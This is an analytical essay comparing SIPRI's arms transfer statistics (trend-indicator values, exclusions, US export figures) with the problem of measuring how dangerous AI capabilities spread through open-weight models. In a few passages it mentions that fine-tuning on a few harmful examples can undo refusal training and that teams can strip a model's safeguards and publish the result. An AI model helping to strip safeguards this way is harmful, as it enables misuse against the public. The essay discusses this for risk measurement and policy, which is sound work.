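# Measuring the spread of dangerous AI capabilities: lessons from arms trade statistics

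## What it means to count the spread of weapons and of AI capabilities

Arms transfer statistics record weapons moving from suppliers in one country to recipients in another. The main public collection is the Arms Transfers Database of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which covers major arms (large weapons such as aircraft, ships, tanks and missiles) from 1950 to the last full calendar year. SIPRI revises the whole series annually, and the March 2026 edition replaced all of SIPRI's earlier transfer figures. People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence now want a comparable way to measure how quickly dangerous AI capabilities spread, meaning how fast the number or variety of actors able to use them is growing.

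### Why anyone counts

Most states and armed groups at war fight with weapons that come mainly or wholly from abroad. *International arms flows* (Wezeman, 2018) gives this as a reason to track deliveries, since they are evidence of who is sustaining a war and who might have the leverage to end it. An arms build-up in a tense region can also be an early warning. Outsiders use the figures to check whether governments follow their own export laws and United Nations arms embargoes, and defence ministries use them to see what a rival is acquiring.

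The first reason to count AI capabilities is that people can misuse them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It also cites security analyses by AI companies that found malicious actors and state-associated groups using AI tools in cyber operations. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), the cyber risk starts to materialise in October 2026, with a rush of critical software vulnerabilities. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, AI developers and government testing institutes now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack aided by AI as a credible concern.

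If the danger is credible, it matters a great deal whether only a handful of governments have the capability or any criminal group with a rented server does. Lopez Conte (2026), in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, argues that policy has fallen behind the spread of such AI among malicious non-state actors. The British government's AI Security Institute, which produces the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, tests some open models partly to understand how capabilities diffuse. There is also some political demand for measurement. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Such a body would presumably want figures on how far dangerous capabilities have spread.

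The spread of AI capabilities is not bad in itself. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) covers a brief in which a United Nations scientific panel presented adapting openly available models as a good way for countries to build their own expertise. A rise in the number of people and organizations with a capability could mean more hospitals with a useful tool, more attackers, or both.

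### Models, weights and compute

The AI models at issue consist largely of weights, which are numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights by training the model on large amounts of data, and developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who has the finished weights can run and alter the model without paying those costs.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People can use a closed model only through a service that its developer or a partner runs, such as a chatbot or a connection for other software. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to full publication of weights, data and code. Many people call open-weight models "open source", but most developers who publish weights do not publish their training data or code.

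Fine-tuning means training a finished model on additional data to suit it to a task. A hospital might fine-tune a model to take medical notes. Fine-tuning on only a small number of harmful examples can also undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. A derivative model is one made by altering another model's weights.

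Compute is the processing power that developers use to train a model and that users, or the companies serving them, use to run it. It comes from specialised chips, usually in data centres. Someone who has a model's weights cannot run the model without compute.

### Five questions

Anyone who sets out to count weapons or AI capabilities has to settle five things:

1. What is the item?
2. What is it worth?
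3. At what moment does it count?
4. Who is the supplier, and who is the recipient?
5. What does the count miss?

One example of the spread of weapons is a battle tank that one government sells to another. For AI, an example is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

A tank is easy to define. SIPRI includes tanks among its major arms but leaves out small arms, ammunition and most light weapons because the available sources are too thin to support meaningful totals. It is less obvious what to count for an AI model such as GLM-5.3. A count could cover only the original weights or include every derivative that other people make from them. Another option is to count the chips that run models instead. Tse and colleagues advise developers to assess an open release as a range of possible later variants rather than as one system. Staff at Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, helped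 write that advice. A register with a single entry for GLM-5.3 would leave out the variants most likely to cause concern.

Valuing tanks takes some judgement, since ten worn-out second-hand tanks are worth less than ten new ones. A statistician can add up prices, or can do as SIPRI does and assign each weapon a trend-indicator value, which measures the volume of arms delivered regardless of the price paid. A model that is free to download has no price, so it has to be valued by its size, its training compute, or its performance on tests. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 at the top of the open-weight models on one index of cyber ability, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. But a test of the model as released may understate what it can do. Tse and colleagues want evaluators to judge open weights by what a well-resourced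 group could get them to do through fine-tuning.

A tank sale can be counted when the government licenses the export, when the buyer signs the order, or when the tank arrives, possibly years later. Two statisticians who choose different moments will publish different totals for the same year. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages that only loosely resemble these. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Broader access and an online service followed, and Z.ai published the full weights once it had finished its safety evaluations and release preparations. The spread of the capability could be dated from the opening of the service or from the publication of the weights. Z.ai could still cut off customers of the online service, but it lost that control when it published the weights, so publication is probably the more important date for misuse. A stricter count might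 use the date of the first download, or the date when someone other than Z.ai first got the model running.

Arms transfers have identifiable suppliers and recipients, at least in principle. Wezeman defines an international arms flow as a deliberate handover from a supplier in one country to a recipient in another. The supplier may be a government, or a company or trader acting with or without a government's permission, and the recipient may be an army, a militia or an international organisation. Z.ai is clearly the supplier of GLM-5.3, but the model has no particular recipient. Any recipient can also become a supplier. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team could remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Anyone counting transfers would then need a rule for whether to attribute that one to Z.ai, the team, or the website that hosts the file.

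Every count of arms is incomplete. Wezeman found that no one continuously collects data on illegal or clandestine arms flows. A Norwegian database of the authorised trade in small arms closed in 2017 when its funding stopped. The gaps are likely to be larger for AI. Kolja Brockmann, writing for SIPRI on export controls and AI, points out that transfers of models are almost always intangible, so officials may need audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. Export controls also generally exempt software and information in the public domain, so publishing open weights may leave no official paperwork, whereas a tank sale usually leaves a licence in a government file. Thefts of weights may also go uncounted, since a successful thief is unlikely to report one. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

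### Where the comparison strains

A tank can be in only one place. This sounds trivial, yet most of the bookkeeping in arms statistics depends on it.

Flow is what moves in a period, such as the tanks delivered to a country in 2025. Stock is what a holder has at a given date. For tanks, simple arithmetic connects the two:

*stock at year's end = stock at the start + imports + home production − exports − losses and retirements*

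Transfer statistics cover only imports and exports. According to Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and Wezeman (2020), in *Transparency in Arms Procurement*, some governments regard the UN Register of Conventional Arms, which concentrates on transfers, as inherently discriminatory because a country that imports its tanks becomes more transparent than one that builds its own. A researcher who can find the missing terms can still complete the sum.

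The total number of times a model's weights are downloaded (a flow) does not show how many holders there are (a stock). Z.ai still has GLM-5.3 after somebody downloads it, and one person may download the file a hundred times while another downloads it once and passes it to a hundred colleagues. The number of copies a holder has also matters less than the number of tanks an army has, because a second copy of the weights on the same computer adds practically nothing. Compute limits how much work a holder can get out of the model.

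Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no one can take them back. Hosting sites can remove the model, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real barrier to casual malicious users, but determined ones can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. A surge in tank orders gives neighbouring countries time to react before the tanks arrive, whereas a count that begins at publication starts too late for anyone to stop the transfer. Such a count can't give early warning of the release itself, but it can help defenders prepare and inform the decision about the next model.

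The other large difference is that a tank is a weapon whoever owns it, while a general-purpose model has many uses. A model that may be able to find a flaw in a bank's software also drafts letters and corrects homework. A list of everyone who holds GLM-5.3 would therefore consist mostly of people nobody needs to worry about. Anyone counting dangerous capabilities has to specify which capability, and at what level, before deciding which models belong on the list.

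### Having a capability, running it and using it

An army can own tanks but lack the crews or fuel to operate them, and an army that can operate its tanks may never use them in combat. Possessing an AI model, being able to run it, and using it to do harm are also three different things.

Possession of the weights is the cheapest part. The largest open-weight models need substantial compute and expertise to run and fine-tune, and Tse and colleagues conclude that the added risk from them lies mainly with well-resourced malicious actors. They divide potential users into four groups:

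- ordinary users, who rely on ready-made software and published tricks for getting round safeguards;
- skilled developers, who can do modest fine-tuning on a single machine or server;
- professional teams, who can retrain and re-engineer a model fully;
- well-resourced actors, whose money, data and compute are comparable to a developer's.

Once a capable team has published a version of a model without safeguards, others no longer need the skill to remove them, though they still need compute to run the model. Renting eases that constraint as well. The UN panel mentions rented compute as one ingredient of a modest-cost adaptation, but says that results also depend on data, skills and institutions. A count of those who hold a model will therefore overstate how many can run it, and the size of the error will change as hardware gets cheaper.

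Closed models produce the opposite error, because counting only weights misses people who use a model through an online service. A subscriber has no weights and owns no special chips, yet can start using the model within minutes. The provider can at least watch for abuse and close the account, whereas a developer who has published weights cannot see what people do with them or trace an attack back to a particular copy.

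Actual use is the hardest of the three to count. One narrow precedent is the Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology* index, which covers the use of AI for surveillance in 176 countries. It does not distinguish lawful uses from unlawful ones. Even when researchers can see that somebody is using a technology, they need to make a further judgement, usually with more evidence, to call the use harmful.

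### No AI counterpart yet

No established AI counterpart to the arms transfer databases appears to exist as of December 2026, though a little-known or unpublished one may. Many other measures of AI do exist. The Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) reviews the field of composite scores and traces the idea to a 2017 proposal. The OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page lists a July 2026 index that covers national AI capabilities, policy, research, infrastructure and skills. Researchers at Georgetown University's CSET proposed continuously tracking scientific publications and test results, which would show how fast a field is moving but not who can use what it produces. Epoch AI, which produces the cyber index on which GLM-5.3 leads the open models, keeps separate datasets on models, chip sales and data centres.

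These pieces are useful, and several measure stocks or progress better than any arms database does, but none is a running list of who passed which dangerous capability to whom, and when. Treating the spread of AI as something like the arms trade therefore partly means proposing what such a list could contain.

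## How SIPRI values weapons deliveries

SIPRI's Arms Transfers Database is the closest thing to a running list of who supplied which major weapons to whom. It includes a register of individual deals, which gives the weapon, the number, the dates and the two parties. According to SIPRI's *Sources and methods*, SIPRI adds a deal only once there is reliable evidence that a buyer has placed an order or that deliveries have begun, and it puts uncertain numbers in brackets. The database also gives totals, which need a common unit because there is no obvious way to add together different weapons, such as frigates and guided bombs.

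SIPRI's unit is the trend-indicator value, or TIV.

### From a weapon to a number

SIPRI begins with a set of core weapons whose unit production costs are public. Most of these are American because the United States publishes such costs, according to *How Big Is the International Arms Trade?* (2018) by Perlo Freeman, a former SIPRI researcher. SIPRI converts the costs into constant 1990 prices to remove the effect of inflation. The result is the weapon's trend-indicator value (TIV).

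For most other weapons SIPRI has no production cost, so it compares them with the core weapons. An older methods note, SIPRI's *Sources and methods for arms transfers data* for 2001, sets out the comparison in four steps:

1. Find the core weapon whose description is closest.
2. Compare size and performance, meaning weight, speed, range and payload. A combat aircraft of 15,000 kg goes up against one of similar size.
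3. Compare other features, such as the electronics, engine, armament and materials, and whether a vehicle has tracks or wheels.
4. Make the comparison with a core weapon from the same period.

SIPRI lists nearly the same characteristics today, but it does not explain how much each one counts or how much a better radar, for example, raises a weapon's value. An outsider can therefore understand the steps but can't expect to get the same number by repeating them.

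The purpose of all this is to give similar weapons similar values, so a tank that a government donates counts for as much as one that it sells. (American export controls treat AI chips in a comparable way, rating them by processing performance rather than price.)

SIPRI then adjusts for condition. A weapon that has already served in another country's forces gets 40 per cent of the value of a new one, or 66 per cent if the supplier has significantly refurbished or modified it. These are flat rates, and in 2001 SIPRI acknowledged that the real differences between one used weapon and another may be huge. The full sum for a delivery is:

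*value of delivery = number delivered × value of one new weapon × condition (1 if new, 0.66 if refurbished, 0.40 if used)*

SIPRI illustrates the sum with deliveries from 2025. The table below adds an example of refurbished tanks from *Measuring International Arms Transfers* (Holtom, Bromley and Simmel, 2012).

| Delivery | Number | Value of one when new (million TIV) | Condition | Total (million TIV) |
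|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-15 combat aircraft, United States to Qatar, 2025 | 6 | 75 | 1 | 450 |
| Used Rafale combat aircraft, France to Croatia, 2025 | 4 | 55 | 0.40 | 88 |
| Trent-700 engines, United Kingdom to United Arab Emirates, 2025 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| Refurbished Leopard 2 tanks, Germany to Singapore, 2011 | 59 | 4 | 0.66 | 155.76 |

The engines were for tanker aircraft that the Emirates bought from France. SIPRI lists a major component separately when its supplier is not the supplier of the aircraft, ship or vehicle that carries it. To avoid counting the engines twice, it subtracts their value from that of the aircraft, as SIPRI's *Sources and methods for arms transfers data* for 2007 explains. SIPRI also includes weapons that a recipient builds under a foreign licence.

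SIPRI's values vary widely from one weapon to another. *Estimating the level of UK defence exports on a deliveries basis* (Lee, Zagdanski and colleagues, 2022), a British government study, uses SIPRI's figures for weapons that foreign buyers ordered from Britain in 2013. Three frigates for Indonesia came to 588.75 million TIV and 2,400 guided bombs for Saudi Arabia came to 48 million, so one frigate counts for about as much as 9,800 guided bombs.

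### What happens when one comparison changes

SIPRI values most weapons by matching each to another weapon, so a different match can change a country's share of the trade even if deliveries stay the same.

Qatar, for example, received 48 combat aircraft from the United States and 13 from France in 2021–25, according to *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026). If we assume for simplicity that all the American aircraft were new F-15s at 75 million TIV each and all the French ones were new Rafales at 55 million each, the American deliveries total 3,600 million TIV and the French 715 million, which gives France 16.6 per cent of the combined total.

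Suppose, hypothetically, that SIPRI decided the F-15 was the right comparator for the Rafale and raised the Rafale's value to 75 million as well. The French deliveries would come to 975 million and France's share would rise to 21.3 per cent, even though Qatar would have the same aircraft.

Such a change would affect a trend much less. SIPRI applies any revision to the whole series back to 1950, so the value of French deliveries in earlier years would rise too. If Rafales made up the same proportion of French exports in two periods, the percentage change between them would stay the same. This is a good reason to trust SIPRI's figures, whose unit it calls a trend indicator, more for changes over time than for close rankings between suppliers.

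### Why SIPRI groups years in fives

SIPRI counts a weapon when it arrives. In most of the years that Lee and colleagues examined, less than 1 per cent of British export orders by volume were delivered in the year they were placed, so counting orders instead would record most of these weapons in an earlier year.

Deliveries also come in large, uneven batches. The three Indonesian frigates, which all arrived in 2014, accounted for over 60 per cent of the recorded British orders from 2013. Holtom and colleagues put German exports at 2.5 billion TIV in 2010 and 1.2 billion in 2011, which would look like a collapse if seen without other years. SIPRI therefore publishes its main results as totals or annual averages for five-year periods.

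Five-year figures can hide recent changes. Ukraine received substantially less in 2025 than in either 2023 or 2024, mostly because the United States cut its military aid, but the five-year figures show only that Ukraine had the largest growth of any recipient. In Deen's *Global Arms Flow Jump Nearly 10 per cent as European Demand Soars*, Natalie Goldring of the Acronym Institute says that sharp geopolitical swings are hard to capture even with five-year periods, and that the latest period does not cover the 2026 attacks on Iran. AI changes so quickly that a five-year average would be close to useless for tracking it.

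### The results for 2021–25

World transfers of major arms grew by 9.2 per cent between 2016–20 and 2021–25, the biggest rise since 2011–15. SIPRI's *Global arms flows jump nearly 10 per cent as European demand soars* (2026) puts this down overwhelmingly to deliveries to Ukraine and other European states. George and colleagues identified 66 states as suppliers. Five of them made 70 per cent of all exports:

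| Supplier | Share of world exports, 2016–20 (%) | Share of world exports, 2021–25 (%) | Change in volume (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36 | 42 | +27 |
| France | 8.8 | 9.8 | +21 |
| Russia | 21 | 6.8 | −64 |
| Germany | 5.4 | 5.7 | +15 |
| China | 5.5 | 5.6 | +11 |

The American lead is too large for any plausible change of comparator to threaten. The order of Russia, Germany and China is much less secure, because just over one percentage point separates them.

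Ukraine's share of world imports rose from 0.1 to 9.7 per cent, making it the largest recipient. India followed with 8.2 per cent, then Saudi Arabia with 6.8, Qatar with 6.4 and Pakistan with 4.2. Europe more than trebled its imports and became the largest importing region for the first time since the 1960s. Imports fell in Africa, the Middle East, and Asia and Oceania. The fall in Asia was mainly due to China, whose imports dropped by 72 per cent.

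### What the cut-offs leave out of the war in Ukraine

Small arms and ammunition are not the only things that SIPRI leaves out. Its main exclusions are:

- drones under 150 kg when loaded, apart from one-way attack drones, which SIPRI treats as missiles;
- artillery with a calibre under 100 mm;
- ammunition, including ordinary unguided shells and rockets, although guided shells count;
- small arms and light weapons, apart from portable guided missiles;
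- trucks, support equipment and most components;
- training, repairs and other services, along with transfers of technology.

Other arms trade researchers make similar choices. The handbook chapter *The arms trade* finds that most research and data collection concentrates on finished conventional weapons, rather than on spare parts, training or technology with both military and civilian uses.

The war in Ukraine is a hard test of SIPRI's list because the list leaves out unguided shells. A K-9 self-propelled gun counts for 4.5 million TIV, but the shells it fires count for nothing, however many thousands a supplier sends. George and colleagues give Russia only 0.4 per cent of world arms imports in 2021–25. That figure includes Iranian missiles and attack drones and North Korean missiles and artillery, but not North Korean shells, which were probably at least as important to the Russian army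 as the guns. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how much Russia has depended on foreign help, though it is a fair measure of its imports of major arms.

SIPRI counts a 200 kg surveillance drone, but not a small quadcopter that finds targets for artillery or drops a grenade and flies back. Since SIPRI gives no minimum weight for one-way attack drones, even a tiny drone that crashes into a tank would seem to count as a missile, provided that a foreign supplier delivered it complete for military use. But Ukraine assembles most of its small attack drones itself from imported motors and electronics. SIPRI excludes the imported parts because they are components, and the finished drones because they are made domestically.

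The exclusions distort Ukraine's own figure less, because its suppliers have also sent large numbers of tanks, guns, air defence systems and guided missiles. Even with them, Ukraine ranks first in the world. But the figure understates the aid in ways that differ between suppliers. A country that mainly sent shells, training or spare parts will look less generous than one that sent aircraft. Much of the early aid also came from old stocks, which SIPRI counts at 40 per cent of the value of new weapons.

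In 2025, at least 25 states agreed to buy American major arms for Ukraine. SIPRI records these as American exports because the United States delivers the weapons, even though other governments pay for them. That seems right for a measure of where weapons come from, but it would mislead anyone who used it to judge how generous each country was.

SIPRI revises its cut-offs when warfare changes. In 2001 it excluded guided bombs that have no engine. It added turrets for ships and armoured vehicles in 2006. In 2007 it added the guided bombs, along with guided shells, because they had become widespread and as important as other short-range guided missiles. Under the 2001 rules, the guided bombs that Ukraine has received would not have counted. Small drones seem an obvious candidate for the next revision, but SIPRI would need reliable public information about how many are transferred, and that information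 may not exist.

### Unauthorised deliveries

SIPRI has long required that the supplier hand over weapons voluntarily, which excludes captured weapons and those that defectors bring with them. But it has changed its rule on illegal deliveries, meaning those made without proper authorisation from the government of the supplier or the recipient. Its notes for 2001 and 2007 included these deliveries, but its current methods page excludes them in a sentence that is otherwise almost the same. SIPRI gives neither a date nor a reason for the change.

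It isn't clear how much this has changed in practice. George and colleagues still list Iranian deliveries to the Houthi armed group in Yemen, which make up 9.1 per cent of Iran's exports. Presumably SIPRI treats these as authorised because the Iranian government wanted them to happen. But George and colleagues also list four pieces of artillery and at least one air defence system that unknown suppliers sent to the Rapid Support Forces, one side in Sudan's civil war. SIPRI can hardly know whether a government authorised these deliveries if it doesn't know who the supplier was.

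The effect on the totals is probably small, because few private smugglers deal in frigates or combat aircraft. It would be larger for AI chips and other goods that fit in a suitcase. Either rule is defensible, but readers need to know which one applies. Comparing a figure from an old SIPRI yearbook with one from today's database would mix the two rules, and SIPRI warned in 2007 against combining different editions in any case.

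### Who checks the values

Perlo Freeman objected in 2018 that SIPRI published no full list of its values and did not disclose how it matched other weapons to the American ones. One team member set the values, and nobody had formally reviewed them since the early 2000s.

Once SIPRI has recorded a delivery of a weapon, anyone can calculate the weapon's unit value by downloading the data and dividing the total value by the number delivered. Lee and colleagues did this in 2022 and found that a weapon with many recorded deals had the same unit value each time. They had difficulty valuing weapons that nobody had yet delivered. For a few of these, such as the Brimstone missile, they found no earlier deal anywhere in the world and had to estimate a value from other weapons of the same type.

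The reasoning behind the values is harder to trace. In 2001 SIPRI stated that it documented all its sources and calculations in its own database but did not publish them. SIPRI staff could therefore retrace a decision, but an outsider who thought it was wrong could not.

Little appears to have changed since 2018. SIPRI gives four worked examples on its current page instead of a list of values, and it describes no review process. SIPRI may well discuss the values internally. If it does, it could answer the criticism with little extra work by publishing a list and a short justification for each match.

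Perlo Freeman's example shows why a review might matter. SIPRI gave the Russian Su-30MK the same value as the American F-35, which is not absurd but would surprise many air forces. The Su-30MK is large and fast and has a long range, so it should score well on the physical characteristics that SIPRI compares. The F-35 is a newer design whose main advantages, stealth and electronics, are much harder to score.

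One such match could change a country's ranking. If aircraft matched to the F-35 made up 40 per cent of Russian exports in 2021–25 and a reviewer halved their value (both numbers are made up), Russia's total would fall by a fifth. Its share of world exports would go from 6.8 to about 5.5 per cent, putting it behind Germany and China. The 64 per cent fall in its exports since 2016–20 would stay the same, provided that these aircraft had made up the same proportion of the earlier exports.

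Despite his complaints, Perlo Freeman considers the TIV the best available quantitative measure of conventional arms transfers. He thinks the values of particular weapons are open to debate, but that the link to real American production costs gives the whole system an objective basis.

### Why the values fit prices badly

TIV figures are poor estimates of the financial value of a country's arms trade, although they look like sums of money and people often read them that way. Perlo Freeman found that a country's TIV total often correlates poorly with the financial value of its trade, where that value is known.

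Two German deals in Holtom and colleagues show how poorly price and TIV can match. Chile bought 146 used Marder infantry fighting vehicles for about $9.5 million, or roughly $65,000 each. SIPRI values a used Marder at 0.7 million TIV, or 102 million TIV for the whole order. The United States ordered 345 Lakota helicopters of German design for $3 billion, of which $2 billion was for twenty years of support. That leaves about $2.9 million per helicopter, which SIPRI values at 2.2 million TIV. The United States therefore paid around fourteen times as much per unit of TIV as Chile did.

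SIPRI replies that it did not develop the database to assess the financial value of the trade. In 2007 SIPRI gave three reasons why it could not have used prices even if it had wanted to:

- In many cases there is no reliable public price.
- A known price usually covers the whole deal, including spare parts, ammunition and training.
- Discounts and the terms of loans often remain secret.

A count by price would also record an expensive weapon given as aid as zero, even though it strengthens the recipient's army. The Marders are nearly a gift, so they would be recorded as almost nothing.

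This is a convincing answer to anyone who wants the TIV to track prices, but a less convincing defence of the values themselves, because SIPRI still starts from cost. In the older notes it assumed that a combat aircraft bought for $10 million is twice the military resource of one bought for $5 million, and that a submarine bought for $100 million is ten times the resource of the $10 million aircraft. But as SIPRI mentioned, a government may overpay to keep a factory open, or charge the development of new technology to one weapon when several others will use it. If either applies to a core weapon, the excess cost inflates the value of everything SIPRI matches to it.

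SIPRI has also described what it measures in different ways. Holtom and colleagues wrote that the TIV is meant to reflect "military capability", while SIPRI now prefers "military resources". In 2001 SIPRI distinguished a resource from its effect. An F-16 flown by well-trained and well-integrated forces has far greater military value than the same aircraft in less capable hands, but its TIV is the same. On this account, the TIV measures the weapons that armed forces have received, not what they can do with them.

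Lee and colleagues call the TIV "internally valid", meaning that one can compare flows of different weapons and years within SIPRI's data, but not compare a TIV with the money value of exports. They also warn that it might distort the relative values of different kinds of equipment, such as ships and engines. They suggest testing this by picking one commonly traded item, such as the Super Lynx helicopter, and expressing the value of every other weapon as a number of helicopters, once in TIV and once in actual prices. A Typhoon combat aircraft is worth 4.8 helicopters in TIV. A very different number based on the British government's confidential order data would show where the TIVs were off.

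### Secrecy and the Russian complaint

SIPRI works entirely from public sources, including newspapers, trade magazines, company reports, parliamentary records and blogs. Perlo Freeman says photographs of military parades can help confirm a delivery. The information is usually good for large weapons, but for missiles and lighter armoured vehicles, which armies buy in large numbers, SIPRI often has to estimate the size of an order or guess how quickly the supplier is filling it. SIPRI acknowledged in 2001 that it kept its estimates low and that they might well be too low.

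A government that becomes more secretive can therefore appear to export less. Igor Korotchenko, director of the Centre for Analysis of World Arms Trade in Moscow, made this complaint after SIPRI reported that Russian exports had fallen by 53 per cent between 2014–18 and 2019–23. Russia stopped publishing details of its export contracts after it invaded Ukraine, partly to protect its customers from American sanctions. According to Military Africa's *SIPRI's Russian Arms Export Data Questioned for Accuracy* (2024), Korotchenko concluded that the sanctions had reduced Russia's disclosures but not its deliveries, and he called Western assessments part of an information war.

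His own estimate was $13.75 billion a year. He divided Russia's outstanding export orders, worth about $55 billion, by the four years he assumed a long-term contract takes to complete.

The complaint has some force, but this estimate is weak. An order book lists promised deliveries, and Russia had strong reasons after 2022 to keep new weapons for its own army. Dividing the orders by four assumes that Russia fills them on schedule, which is in dispute. The result is also in dollars, so it can't be compared with a fall in TIV. If Russian exports had stayed level, SIPRI would have missed more than half of them in 2019–23, even though aircraft, ships and air defence systems are hard to hide and many buyers display them publicly.

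Later evidence also points to a real decline in Russian arms exports. George and colleagues attribute most of the fall up to 2021–25 to much smaller deliveries to Algeria, China and Egypt. They found at least 68 Russian combat aircraft awaiting export at the end of 2025, compared with 936 American ones. India, still Russia's largest customer, got 70 per cent of its imported arms from Russia in 2011–15 and 40 per cent in 2021–25.

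But the exact size of the fall is uncertain. SIPRI's researchers think their estimate for Algeria may be too low, because Algeria is often secretive and there were several unverified reports of deals with Russia. They also had trouble making reliable estimates of American deliveries to Ukraine in 2025, because the United States had become notably more secretive about them. Fleurant, writing as a member of SIPRI's data team, described a general decline in reporting by states and international organisations over several years. If that continues, some apparent changes in the arms trade will reflect changes in what governments publish.

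### Weapons made at home

The largest gap in the database is there by design. A tank that a country builds for its own army never appears.

Import shares can be a misleading guide to how fast a country is arming. China received 1.3 per cent of world arms imports in 2021–25, down from 5.2 per cent in 2016–20, while Qatar received 6.4 per cent. These figures don't show that China was arming more slowly than Qatar, or more slowly than before. George and colleagues attribute the fall to China's growing production of its own weapons, and they explain part of South Korea's 54 per cent drop the same way. Iran also barely appears as an importer, yet it attacked Israel in 2025 mostly with missiles it had made itself. An AI count limited to cross-border transfers would similarly miss a dangerous model that an American company trained at home on American chips and kept there.

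Lopes da Silva (2018), in *Filling arms production data gaps*, called the lack of data on domestic production perhaps the main shortcoming of SIPRI's databases. He proposed to fill the gap by using reference books such as Jane's naval yearbooks to identify the weapons a country had built for its own forces, then valuing each one in SIPRI's own unit, the TIV. Adding exports gives the country's total output. SIPRI let him use its internal database, which already listed some domestic purchases.

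He tried this for Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela from 1960 to 2015. On average the five countries produced 72.1 million TIV of major arms a year and exported only 11.8 million. Argentina produced 79.3 million and exported just 0.74 million. Brazil was the only substantial exporter, and its own forces still took more than three quarters of its output. Many scholars had blamed the crisis of the Brazilian arms industry on the loss of foreign customers after the Iran–Iraq war. Lopes da Silva's figures suggest that they had paid too little attention to demand from Brazil's own military.

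The test covered only five South American countries, whose arms industries are tiny next to those of China or the United States, where much more of the production is secret. Extending the method would also carry over a weakness in the TIV, which ignores changes in the cost of making the same weapon. Argentina began building the last two of its six Espora-class frigates in 1983, nearly cancelled them, resumed work after 1997, and took delivery in 2000 and 2004. Their costs must have been very different from that of the first ship, which entered service in 1985.

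Scholars have long argued about the quality of arms data. Lopes da Silva cites lengthy discussions by Kolodziej and by Fei in 1979 and by Brzoska in 1982, but he finds that the subject has come up only occasionally given how much research depends on the data. SIPRI would need more staff and new sources to collect the domestic figures he wanted, but it would not need a new unit of measurement.

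## Dollar values, export licences and reports to the United Nations

SIPRI's trend-indicator values don't measure how much money countries make or spend in the arms trade. Dollar totals have to come from official figures, which can differ by more than a factor of four. The US Congressional Research Service (CRS) put worldwide arms deliveries at $46.2 billion in 2015, while the State Department's dataset, World Military Expenditures and Arms Transfers (WMEAT), put that year's trade at $192 billion. Perlo Freeman compared the two in 2018 and found that they differ mainly in how they treat one kind of American sale.

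### Why two American totals differed fourfold

American weapons reach foreign governments by two main routes. In a foreign military sale, the US government makes the agreement and hires an American company to supply the goods. In a direct commercial sale, the company sells directly to the foreign government and needs a licence from the State Department.

The Pentagon publishes detailed figures for foreign military sales and corrects them in later years. The figures include services such as training and repairs. Perlo Freeman thought they were accurate, as far as an outsider can tell. Deliveries averaged about $16 billion a year in 2012–16.

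The State Department's figures for direct commercial sales are much worse. The department leaves out services, which companies do not have to report, and never revises the figures. They also fluctuate in ways that real trade could not. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, searched customs records for the same sales, excluding temporary exports and deliveries to American forces abroad.

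| Year | Direct commercial sales, State Department ($ billion) | Direct commercial sales, GAO ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 30.1 | 9.6 |
| 2006 | 31.6 | 11.0 |
| 2007 | 8.9 | 11.8 |
| 2008 | 33.6 | 12.0 |
| 2009 | 5.2 | 13.3 |

Perlo Freeman thinks the State Department's three high figures include equipment shipped to American troops in countries such as Japan and Iraq. The low figures may come from licences that companies have used up and returned. An equipment licence lasts four years, so a company that returns it at the end reports its early shipments too late to be included in those years' totals.

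CRS considers these figures so unreliable that it leaves out direct commercial sales, which is a large omission because the United States is the world's biggest arms exporter. WMEAT overcounts these sales because it assumes that companies eventually deliver everything the State Department licenses. Many licences are for supplying and maintaining American forces overseas. Licences for services can run for ten years, and companies often deliver less than the licence allows. The State Department may also count a service agreement again in every year that it stays in force, although the department's wording is unclear.

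Bromley and Trittenbach's *The financial value of states' arms exports*, in SIPRI's 2018 yearbook, lists American commercial licences worth between $21 billion and $75 billion a year in 2012–15. As a rough estimate, if companies had spread deliveries under each year's licences evenly over four years, deliveries in 2015 would have been about $49 billion, compared with the official figure of $4.8 billion. Even $49 billion is only about a third of the gap between the CRS and WMEAT figures. Long service licences, perhaps counted several times, may explain much of the rest, but WMEAT's sources are too opaque for outsiders to check this.

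Perlo Freeman made his own estimate from a Commerce Department report that gives total exports of military equipment by both routes. The report leaves out services, and apparently also satellites and communications equipment. He therefore calculated:

*direct commercial sales = all equipment exports + satellites and communications equipment − (foreign military sales − services)*

In 2014, equipment exports were $20.6 billion and foreign military sales were $15.3 billion. GAO had found that about a third of foreign military sales were services, which leaves about $10.2 billion of equipment. Subtracting that from equipment exports and adding $3.8 billion for satellites and communications equipment, their earlier annual average, gives about $14.2 billion in direct commercial sales. The official figure was $3.9 billion. Perlo Freeman tried a range of assumptions and estimated $10–15 billion a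 year, including about $1 billion for sales that need no licence, mostly to Canada.

SIPRI's records of individual deliveries support him. The volume of direct commercial sales, measured in TIV, fell by only 16 per cent between 2005–09 and 2012–16, whereas the official average for 2012–16 is about 60 per cent lower than GAO's average for 2005–09.

Adding $10–15 billion to the CRS total gives roughly $56–61 billion for 2015. That total is probably still too low, because CRS also underestimates some European countries' exports. It put Italian deliveries in 2015 at $1.8 billion, while the European Union's annual report, which uses data from member governments, put them at $3.6 billion.

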